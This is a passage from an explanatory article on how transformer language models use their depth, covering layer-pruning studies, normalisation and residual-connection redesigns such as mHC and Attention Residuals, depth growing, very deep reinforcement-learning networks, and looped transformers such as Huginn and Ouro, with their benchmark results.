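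The last test compared a small model with a large one. Csordás and colleagues trained about 1,300 linear maps to predict the stream at each of the 48 layers of Qwen 2.5 14B from each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so the middle of one model predicted the middle of the other. The larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers. If it used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the smaller model should have predicted the early layers well and the added ones badly. The maps took 80 GPU-days to train, so the researchers tested only one pair of models. The pattern shows only which layers match best, so the larger model could still do some computation that the smaller one doesn't.

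Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers seemed to process each token independently, and information began to move between tokens only at around layer 40, after which all the earlier computation mattered. Models with similar designs can therefore distribute work across their layers differently, and Llama's half-way point is not a general rule.

### Design or training

A transformer might waste depth because of its design or because of how developers train it. To separate the two causes, Csordás and colleagues trained models of 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic. They compared an ordinary transformer with MoEUT, a looped mixture-of-experts transformer that several of them had designed earlier. Because MoEUT reuses its weights, anything it learns to do in early layers is also available in later ones.

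The researchers trained one version of each design to predict both questions and answers, and another to predict only the answers. Questions are mostly unpredictable, so a model trained to predict them may use many of its layers to do so.

All the models trained from scratch, including the ordinary transformer, used more layers for the later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT and in models trained to predict only the answers. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 36% when trained to predict both questions and answers, and 63% when trained to predict only answers. The ordinary transformer scored 41% and 48%. So although MoEUT used more of its depth in both cases, it was more accurate than the ordinary transformer only when trained to predict answers alone.

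Both the design and the training objective seem to matter, but the evidence is thin because the researchers judged depth use by inspecting four examples by hand. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic for 10,000 steps, which barely changed how it used its layers. The pattern may therefore be hard to change after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

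Other studies, of models trained for a single task, also suggest that training matters. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to chain facts without writing anything look up successive facts in successive layers. Learning four-fact chains took 100 times the basic training budget, or five times the basic budget with a curriculum that started with shorter chains. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares models with eight, 16 and 32 layers that answer logic questions directly. The deeper models beat the eight-layer one only when training included an extra corrective objective.

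### What happens when researchers remove layers

If the deeper layers do little, it should be possible to delete them. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of consecutive layers that least changed the direction of the residual stream and joined the remaining layers. They then repaired the join with a small amount of fine-tuning.

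Llama 2 70B could lose up to about half of its 80 layers with little effect on its MMLU accuracy, which then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing about 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. Removing the deepest layers, apart from the final one, worked almost as well as searching for the best block to remove. However, after fine-tuning to repair the pruned models, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed, without a threshold.

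Llama 2 70B lost accuracy as soon as layers were removed on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues suggested that deep layers might be important either for reasoning or for any task in which a model writes many tokens before answering. To distinguish these explanations, they tested the model on MMLU with written reasoning, and accuracy again stayed flat until many layers had been removed. This favours the reasoning explanation, although the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% without written reasoning.

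Removing one layer at a time shows a similar contrast between mathematics and knowledge. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) disabled each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in turn. On two mathematics benchmarks, disabling layer 15 or 18 of Llama's 32 layers, or layer 23 of Qwen's 28, cut accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, disabling any single layer cut accuracy by at most 10–30%.

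Nepal and colleagues also tested versions of each model that had received instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, or training on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The same layers were critical in every version, so training that improved mathematical reasoning did not make the models depend on different layers, at least at this size.

How much a layer appears to matter also depends on how the model is tested. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored MMLU in different ways. When they compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deeper layers also caused large drops. On GSM8K, removing any one of several layers in Qwen3 8B, including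 layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

These large drops do not show that a layer performs reasoning. A written solution contains many tokens, and slight damage at each one can add up to a wrong answer. Disabling a layer also gives the layers above it inputs unlike those in training. Results depend on the experimental setup too, as two studies that used HellaSwag illustrate. Song and colleagues, who removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B, found that only the early layers were important for the benchmark. Gromov and colleagues, who removed blocks of layers from a larger model, found that removing any deep layers hurt performance. The finding that mathematics depends on middle or later layers is more secure, because it appears in all three studies.

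### Whether harder problems use more layers

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the Llama measurements to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes and to versions of them trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. They defined effective depth as the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction, and estimated it in several ways. The table gives two of the estimates for GSM8K, with the base model first and the reasoning-trained version second.

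| Model size | Layers | Layer where additions begin to strengthen the stream | Layer where the likeliest tokens begin to match the final ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 / 16 | 23 / 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 11 / 16 | 24 / 25 |
| 14B | 48 | 30 / 30 | 45 / 44 |
| 32B | 64 | 46 / 42 | 59 / 58 |

Larger models had more effective layers, but these made up a similar share of the total. Reasoning training made no consistent difference to effective layers. Hu and colleagues infer that models trained to write long reasoning improved by using more text, without doing more computation per token. They also found little difference in effective layers between HellaSwag, GSM8K and problems from a 2024 high-school mathematics contest.

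Estimates of how much depth goes unused differ. Refinement begins 43–73% of the way through the model when measured by the direction of the additions, but 86–96% of the way through when measured by the match with the final tokens. The second measure leaves few idle layers. Another estimate put the effective depth of the smallest reasoning-trained model at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

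Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, argue that earlier tests, which used rough categories of difficulty and averaged the results over many tokens, were too loose to detect a difference. They used short family stories with one-word answers instead. For example, if Michael's son John has a sister called Elizabeth, the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories required two to ten family links, with 100 test stories at each length.

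In the smaller models, the correct word emerged at about the same layer for short and long chains. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it emerged several layers earlier for short chains. The researchers also changed one relationship in a story and copied internal vectors between the two versions to trace where the information went. This test used up to 30 examples per setting. On longer chains, models generally began passing information between tokens at earlier layers, and so spent more layers combining it.

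The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, using 1,000 stories. When they adjusted all the weights, the models used more of their layers, and harder stories needed more layers. However, these models lost their general language ability, and their accuracy fell on stories with 11 to 15 links. Models with only limited changes to their attention weights kept their language ability and handled the longer stories, but showed less sign of using depth adaptively. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully adjusted models already used all their layers on the training stories and had none left for longer ones. A general-purpose model also needs some layers for other work, such as combining fragments into words, which may limit how many it can use for a long chain.

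It is also unclear whether refining a prediction is trivial work. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) traced the predictions of four open models through their layers. Early layers mostly guessed common words. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the first half of the model narrowed the candidates to the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, and the second half chose between them. When the researchers inserted vectors from a different task into early layers, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but inserting them into later layers made it answer with an option from the other task. Under the logit lens, the second stage would count as refining the prediction, even though the model chooses its answer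 there.

### What diminishing returns mean for reasoning

The 1/depth pattern describes the average error on ordinary text, little of which takes a long chain of steps to predict. Ye and colleagues, who studied depth on synthetic maths problems, noted that mathematical reasoning makes up a tiny fraction of training data, so its dependence on depth might not show up in perplexity at all. If one token in 1,000 depends on a long chain, and extra layers cut the loss on those tokens from 2 to 1, the average loss falls by 0.001. In Muhtar and colleagues' experiment, the entire gain from 12 to 32 layers was 0.018, and the typical error of the formula fitted to the Chinchilla data is around 0.01. A large improvement in reasoning could therefore go unnoticed in either result.

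Diminishing returns in loss do not rule out a sudden gain in reasoning from extra layers. Measurements inside trained models are stronger evidence against a sudden gain because they show what the layers do. With ordinary pretraining, a deeper model mostly takes smaller steps, and only some larger models use noticeably more layers on harder problems. A developer who goes from 100 layers to 120 reduces the depth term by about 17% and should expect modest gains on most tasks. A jump is still possible on a task that is slightly too hard for the model, if training also teaches the model to use the new layers for it.

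This evidence has gaps. Muhtar and colleagues' controlled comparison stops at 32 layers and 2.3 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The internal measurements come from open models released between 2019 and 2025, and Qwen 3 32B shows that even models of the same generation can differ. Idle-looking layers also do not prove that depth cannot bring further gains, because the arithmetic experiments suggest that an ordinary transformer can make better use of its later layers if it learns to from the start.

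## Changes to training and design that make deep layers do more

Liu and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as one divided by depth, and they suggest that developers may need new designs to make deep layers build on one another instead of averaging. Researchers have since changed how transformers rescale their vectors, how layers pass results upward and how models reach their full depth during training. Most of these changes improve a model without adding layers, so the weakness of deep layers comes at least partly from standard design and training.

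### Normalisation and the curse of depth

Transformers normalise vectors, or rescale them to a standard size. The original 2017 design normalised the residual stream after each addition, which is called Post-LN ("LN" stands for layer normalisation). Most current models use Pre-LN, which normalises only the copy of the stream that each attention or feed-forward step takes as input. Pre-LN makes training more stable, but nothing limits the size of the stream itself.

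*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates how much the growing stream dilutes later additions. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the stream has a length of about √*L* after *L* layers. The 101st layer adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10, which turns the stream by about six degrees. To overwrite the stream, the layer would need an output ten times as long.

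The growing stream also weakens training, as Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, explain. Training adjusts weights by following derivatives, which measure how much a small change in one quantity alters another. If a step computes f(LN(x)) and adds the result to its input x, the derivative of its output with respect to x is

I + f′(LN(x)) × LN′(x)

The identity matrix I comes from the residual connection, which copies x unchanged. The second term is the step's contribution. Normalisation divides x by its size, so LN′(x) shrinks as the stream grows. In deep layers the second term is close to zero, and the layer almost just copies its input.

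Sun and colleagues prove that the variance of the stream, roughly its squared size, grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. In the exponential case, the derivative of the whole stack stays below a fixed limit however many layers it has. The proof assumes that vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed, which is not true of a trained model. But they also measured the derivatives in Llama 2 7B and found that they approached the identity matrix in the deeper layers. In their controlled comparison, Muhtar and colleagues also found that the variance at the last layer rose as they increased the depth from 12 to 32 layers.

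Sun and colleagues tested whether Pre-LN was the cause by training two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. Most layers after the first could be removed from the Pre-LN model with little loss of accuracy. In the Post-LN model, removing early layers did little harm, but removing deep layers reduced accuracy. Going back to Post-LN is not a practical remedy, however, because Post-LN models failed to train at 250 million parameters and above.

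Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer *l* by √*l*. The first layer is unaffected, the fourth layer's input is halved, and the hundredth's is cut to a tenth. Smaller inputs lead to smaller additions to the residual stream, so the stream grows more slowly and each later addition has more effect. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance in the final layer reached about 175 with ordinary Pre-LN and about 25 with the scaling.

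The table gives the results. The last column converts the change in perplexity into a change in loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Perplexity with Pre-LN | Perplexity with scaling | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 17 | 26.73 | 25.76 | 0.04 |
| 250 million | 16 | 21.92 | 20.35 | 0.07 |
| 350 million | 17 | 19.58 | 18.20 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 17.02 | 15.71 | 0.08 |
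| 7 billion (OLMo design) | 3 | 14.7 | 12.2 | 0.19 |

These are large gains for a change that adds no parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model gained about four times as much as Muhtar and colleagues did by adding 20 layers, though the two set-ups differ. The largest gain came from the model with the least training for its size, about three tokens per parameter compared with the roughly 20 recommended in the Chinchilla study. It is unclear how much of that gain would remain after a normal amount of training. However, the scaled 7-billion-parameter model learned slightly more slowly at first and pulled ahead later, so its advantage is not just the result of faster early learning.

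Later studies cast doubt on whether LayerNorm Scaling makes deep layers do more. Sun and colleagues found that removing a deep layer hurt the scaled model more than the ordinary one, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports no benefit on three other measures of depth use, and that the scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models of up to 512 layers, with each method at its own best learning rate. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256. *LayerRoPE*'s own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, was still improving at 512 layers.

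### What each layer receives

In symbols, an ordinary residual connection is

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

where xₗ is the stream that reaches step *l*, and Fₗ is the computation of that attention or feed-forward step. Every earlier output has a weight of one, so a step that needs one particular result has to pick it out of the total.

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. The rule becomes

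Xₗ₊₁ = Bₗ Xₗ + Cₗ Fₗ(Aₗ Xₗ)

where X holds all the streams. The weights in A blend the streams into one vector of ordinary length, which the step processes as usual. C distributes the output back over the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The model learns all three. Since each step still works on a single vector, the amount of arithmetic hardly changes.

The difficulty is that the model applies a B matrix at every step, and the effects of these matrices multiply. If each one amplified the streams by 10%, the signal would be about 2,000 times as large after 80 steps. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Amplification reached up to about 3,000 times, and the loss rose suddenly around training step 12,000.

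Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. With two streams, for example, B could keep 90% of each stream and exchange the other 10%. Multiplying such matrices gives another matrix of the same kind, so the overall signal should neither grow nor shrink. A short procedure approximately enforces the constraint by alternately rescaling rows and columns, and the largest amplification fell to about 1.6. Training took 6.7% longer than with ordinary connections, and the final training loss was 0.021 lower.

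Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, uses attention to choose among earlier results. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, keeps the output of every earlier step separate and gives step *l* the input

hₗ = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

where v₀ is the token's original vector and vᵢ is the output of step *i*. To set the weights, the model compares each output, after normalisation, with a vector wₗ that it has learned for step *l*:

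αᵢ = exp(wₗ · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(wₗ · norm(vⱼ))

The weights always sum to 1. If three earlier outputs had scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights would be about 79%, 11% and 11%. The scores depend on the outputs themselves, so the same step can draw on different layers for different tokens.

Keeping every output adds a lot of overhead when training is spread over many chips. A block version reduces this by adding up the outputs within each of about eight blocks and applying the attention to the block totals. It increased training time by less than 4%.

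The Kimi Team trained models of five sizes with ordinary connections and with both versions of Attention Residuals. At the largest size, with 528 million parameters active per token, the loss was 1.719 with ordinary connections, 1.693 with the block version and 1.692 with the full one. According to the team's fitted curves, the block version matched an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times the computation. A simplified mHC reached 1.694 at the same size, practically the same loss as the block version, which needs much less memory traffic.

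Both companies also tested larger models on benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They trained their models differently, so comparisons make sense only within each company's pair.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek 27B, ordinary | DeepSeek 27B, mHC | Kimi 48B, ordinary | Kimi 48B, Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.8 | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.0 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
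| BIG-Bench Hard | 43.8 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.4 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| TriviaQA | 54.3 | 57.6 | 69.9 | 71.8 |

The Kimi Team's largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the score rose from 36.9% to 44.4%. They take this as a sign that better information flow between layers helps most with multi-step tasks, but the evidence is mixed. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain is 15 more correct answers, some of which could be luck. Scores on GSM8K, which also requires several steps, improved less than scores on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

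There is better evidence that Attention Residuals make extra layers more worthwhile. The Kimi Team compared 25 model shapes, from shallow and wide to deep and narrow, with the same number of active parameters and the same training computation. With ordinary connections, the model with the lowest loss had a vector length about 60 times its number of layers. With Attention Residuals the best ratio was 45, or roughly 20% more layers, and the loss at the best shape fell from 1.847 to 1.802. The Kimi Team doesn't recommend building deeper models because of this result, since layers run one after another and a deeper model answers more slowly.

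### Growing a model from the middle

Depth growing changes only how a model is trained, not its final design. Training starts with a shallow model. At intervals, the developer duplicates a group of middle layers, inserts the copies next to the originals and continues training. The copies start out identical to the originals but have their own weights, so further training can make them different.

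*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a schedule in which a model starts with four layers and gains four at each stage. The number of training steps in each stage is proportional to the model's depth in that stage. A 24-layer model would pass through six stages and use about 72% of the layer computation of a model that had 24 layers throughout. A final phase at full depth adds to this, and Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, put the total at roughly 80% of normal pretraining computation.

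The grown and ordinary models being compared have the same final design. The table shows the 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. The grown model in the table was built by duplicating the exact middle layers at each stage, which worked better than duplicating a predefined middle block. "Reasoning primitives" are short exercises such as "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?".

| Measure | Ordinary | Grown |
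|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Factual questions without a source text | 18.6 | 19.1 |
| Maths word problems | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| Reasoning primitives | 34.6 | 48.0 |

The two models predicted ordinary text equally well, but the grown one was much better at following a chain of assignments, which shows that average loss can fail to reflect a change in reasoning. The grown model also relied more on its late layers. Its predictions kept changing until later in the stack, and the amount its attention steps added rose and fell in a four-layer cycle that matched the duplicated groups. Kapl and colleagues conclude that growing teaches a model to apply similar computation repeatedly. Looped transformers do this by design, and *UpLoop* (2026) uses growing to train them with less compute.

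In a 360-million-parameter model, the same method raised the score on reasoning primitives by only 1.5 points, and the version that duplicated a predefined block lowered it. On GSM8K, training data had a larger effect than growing the model. The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 2.4% and the grown one 5.6%. When Kapl and colleagues increased the share of high-quality mathematical text to 20% in the last part of training, these scores rose to 10.6% and 13.3%.

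### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

The clearest sudden gains from depth come from outside language modelling. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. The robots, which included a humanoid, a four-legged "ant" and a mechanical arm, had no demonstrations to copy.

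Each robot used an actor network, which chose its movements, and a critic network, which estimated how promising an action was. The critic turned the current state and action into one vector and the goal into another, then measured the distance between them. It was trained to identify which future state came from the same attempt as a given action, with states from other attempts as wrong answers. The networks used fully connected layers without attention, with a residual connection around every four layers.

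Earlier work in this field typically used two to five layers. Wang and colleagues increased the depth from four to 64 layers and measured how long each robot stayed near its goal. Scores rose by a factor of two to five on tasks with the arm, more than 20 in long mazes and more than 50 on some humanoid tasks. Scores often jumped at a particular depth, such as eight layers for the ant in a large maze and 64 for the humanoid in a U-shaped maze.

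Greater depth also changed the robots' behaviour. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid still collapsed near the wall with 64 layers but vaulted over it with 256. Performance there kept improving up to 1,024 layers in the critic. The actor had only 512 layers because training became unstable beyond that.

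Extra width was again a poor substitute for depth. On all three tasks where the researchers compared the two, an eight-layer network with 256 units per layer beat four-layer networks with up to 2,048.

Wang and colleagues also investigated why depth helped by having one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. A deeper network therefore explored more and learned more from what it found, and these two benefits reinforced each other.

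This feedback is one reason to doubt that similar jumps would occur in language models. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, so a deeper model does not get better data. When Wang and colleagues trained on fixed records, they found little evidence that depth helped, and four-layer networks were often the best. The objection is weaker for later training, when developers use reinforcement learning on the models' own answers. But the result also depended on the learning method, and several standard reinforcement learning methods gained nothing beyond four layers.

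The effect of adding layers also depends on the starting network. Going from four layers to 64 can take a network past the minimum depth for a task, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. But a frontier language model already has around a hundred layers, each with attention and a larger feed-forward step.

### How large the gains are for language models

None of these methods has produced a sudden, large improvement in a large language model's reasoning. On the Kimi Team's fitted curve, Attention Residuals reduce loss by about 1.3%, while ten times as much computation would reduce it by about 12%. A 20% saving in training computation is valuable to a company that spends heavily on training, but it is well within the ordinary pace of improvement.

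The benchmark gains look bigger than the changes in loss, partly because small gains at each step of a problem compound. With mHC, DeepSeek's GSM8K score rose by seven points. If a typical problem took four independent steps, the success rate per step would have risen only from about 83% to 86%. mHC's advantage in loss shrank slightly as DeepSeek scaled the model from 3 billion to 27 billion parameters.

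Companies have nevertheless adopted these designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that use mHC, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses the block version of Attention Residuals, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. These models differ from their predecessors in many other ways, so we can't tell from their scores how much the new connections contributed.

Depth growing comes closest to producing a sudden gain in reasoning, since it improved results on the short chains of assignments by 13 points without changing the loss. However, the test used a small model and very simple problems, and nobody has shown the same effect at frontier scale. Combining the methods may also bring less than their separate results suggest, because Hyper-connections and Attention Residuals both replace the ordinary residual connection, and LayerNorm Scaling addresses the same growth of the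 residual stream that Attention Residuals limit.

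## How looped transformers reuse their layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, whereas depth growing copies layers and lets the copies' weights diverge from the originals. Looped designs differ in which layers repeat, what input each pass receives and what ends the loop.

### One forward pass through Nanbeige4.2-3B

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, has one of the simplest designs. Raschka, who writes guides to language model design, traced its forward pass in an article on the reports about GPT-6 Astra.

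Each token's vector first passes through 22 layers, each with its own weights. The model then returns the vector to layer 1 and runs all 22 layers again before predicting the next token, so its executed depth is 44. Layer applications 23 to 44 reuse the weights of layers 1 to 22 in order.

Both passes use the same weights, but layer 1 receives different input on each. On the first pass, it receives little more than the token itself. On the second, it receives a vector that already holds the results of 22 layers. A lookup that failed on the first pass because the information it needed was not yet available can therefore succeed on the second.

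The table compares this design with a 22-layer model that runs once and with a 44-layer model of the same width.

| | 22 layers, run once | 22 layers, run twice | 44 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layers | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Layer applications per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| KV cache entries per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

The model has about another one billion parameters, which convert tokens into vectors and back. At two bytes per parameter, the looped model needs about 8 GB for its weights and the 44-layer model about 14 GB. Looping saves only this memory. Training has to work backwards through both passes, so it takes about as much computation as training 44 separate layers.

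The KV cache doubles because each layer produces different keys and values on the second pass. The *Nanbeige4.2-3B* technical report (2026) describes a variant whose two passes shared one cache. This halved the cache size, but the variant consistently gained less from looping, so Nanbeige LLM Lab released the version with separate caches.

The lab also tried more than two passes, which added little ability, slowed training substantially and made it less stable. Training the loop from the start worked much better than converting an ordinary model that had already been trained. The lab gave few details of these trials, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other models.

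Memory can be a serious limit on small machines. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, Halloran (2026) ran the model on an Apple chip with 32 GiB of memory. The software could process a 4,096-token prompt all at once but failed at 8,192 tokens. Processing the prompt in chunks of 256 tokens raised the limit to 11,231 tokens but was slower. Even then, the model completed only three of ten easy file-handling tasks, and six of the seven failures came from running out of memory.

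Halloran attributes the problem to the second pass, saying it doubles the peak memory that attention needs. But the tests did not include a comparable model without a loop, and attention computed this way needs memory that grows with the square of the prompt's length in any transformer. The loop's share of the problem is therefore uncertain.

### Which layers repeat and what ends the loop

The idea dates back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The table sets Nanbeige4.2-3B beside the main designs since then.

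| Design | Layers that repeat | What each pass receives | Number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer (2018) | One layer | Result of the previous pass | Varies by token, up to a limit |
| Huginn (2025) | Four middle layers out of eight | Previous result and the processed input | Random in training, up to 64 in tests |
| Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) | A block of middle layers | Previous result | One to three, chosen for each token |
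| Ouro (2025) | The whole stack of 24 or 48 layers | Previous result | Up to four |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | The whole stack of 22 layers | Previous result | Two |

In the Universal Transformer, a small trained function gives each token a halting probability after every pass. The model adds up these probabilities and stops updating the token once the total exceeds a threshold. One token may therefore go through two passes and the next four.

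Mixture-of-Recursions makes a similar choice with a router, a small network that takes each token's current vector as input. Raschka describes two versions. In one, the router decides at the start whether a token gets one, two or three passes. In the other, it selects at every pass which of the remaining tokens continue. The same word can get different numbers of passes in different sentences, because its vector also reflects the context.

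Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, has a more elaborate loop. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide its eight layers into two entry layers P, four shared layers R and two exit layers C. For an input x and *r* loops, the model computes

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

next-token probabilities = C(sᵣ)

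Here e is the input after the entry layers, and s is the vector that the loop updates. The executed depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers with 32 loops and 260 with 64.

Every loop receives the input e again, along with the previous loop's result. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent. Gradient descent can fit a line to a set of points through small corrections, and it needs the points at every step to calculate the next one. Similarly, if the model received the input only in the first loop, its result would depend on its starting state. Starting from random numbers encourages the model to reach the same result wherever it begins.

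Huginn is also trained with a random number of loops, usually fewer than 32 but occasionally many more. This teaches the exit layers to produce sensible predictions after different numbers of loops, so users can choose how many to run. To save memory, training adjusts the weights using only the last eight loops of each run.

Getting the model to use its loop was difficult. In the first large training run, repeated mixing between tokens made all the token vectors nearly identical, and learning stalled. In another run, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop, so its predictions were as good after one loop as after 32. The run that worked used extra normalisation around each step and a lower learning rate.

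Geiping and colleagues' trained model can stop looping on a token once the predicted probabilities hardly change between passes. Stopping early barely changed its score on a test of conversation quality (5.56 compared with 5.63). Tokens that stop early have no KV cache entries for the remaining passes, so later tokens use the deepest entry available for each earlier token. The model needed on average 3.5 more loops for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, which suggests that the loop count doesn't simply track the number of logical steps in a problem.

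ByteDance's Ouro learns when to stop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, give it an exit gate that estimates, after each pass, the probability λ that the model should stop there. The probability of having stopped by pass *n* is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 after the first three passes, the cumulative probabilities of stopping are 20%, 60% and 88%. With a threshold of 50% the model stops after two passes, and with a threshold of 80% it stops after three. Changing the threshold shifts the balance between speed and accuracy without retraining the model.

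Without a correction, such a gate tends to use the maximum number of passes every time. Later passes usually predict slightly better, so the gate gives them more weight, and they then receive more of the training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a training term that rewards spreading the probability over all the passes. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate alone to continue only where another pass measurably lowers the loss. On MMLU, the model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 passes and 67% with all four. According to Raschka, the released software runs every pass before it picks a result, so stopping early may not save computation in practice.

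### Scores with more loops

Huginn can run with different numbers of loops, so its results show directly what each additional loop adds. The table gives percentages from Geiping and colleagues. SciQ tests recall of science facts.

| Loops | Executed depth | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
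| 8 | 36 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Geiping and colleagues describe HellaSwag scores as close to their peak after eight loops, but the scores rise another six points before levelling off at 16. SciQ scores level off at eight. On all four tests, doubling the loops from 16 to 32 changes the score by less than one point.

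When Huginn wrote out its working, it solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 35% with 32. A version with averaged weights reached 39% with 64 loops, though the averaging accounts for some of that gain. On ARC-Challenge, the score stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, but rose until about 32 loops when it had 25 to 50.

To test whether the loops caused the improvement, the researchers trained a model with the same number of parameters that ran its middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, it solved 1.8% of the GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved 9.0%. The comparison does not control for computation, since the looped model applies 132 layers per token and the other model applies eight.

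Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. After the same 800 billion tokens, OLMo-2 32B scored higher than Huginn on MMLU (59% to 31%) but lower on GSM8K (27% to 35%). These scores fit a looped model that reasons well for its size and knows little, but they could also come from Huginn's training text, which was heavily weighted towards code and mathematics. Later studies make more careful comparisons of loops and layers at equal computation.

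Ouro's results are stronger. Zhu and colleagues compared the two Ouro models, each running four passes, with ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

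On these benchmarks, Ouro roughly matches models with about three times as many parameters, but its four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through a model of 10 billion. Ouro's large lead on MATH500 may be partly due to the last stage of pretraining, which included worked solutions from more than 20 datasets.

Ouro's advantage was smaller after both families had received further training to write long reasoning. The 2.6B model scored 76% on a set of olympiad problems, against 75% for Qwen3 8B. It scored lower than Qwen3 8B on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 65% against 73% in 2024 and 50% against 67% in 2025.

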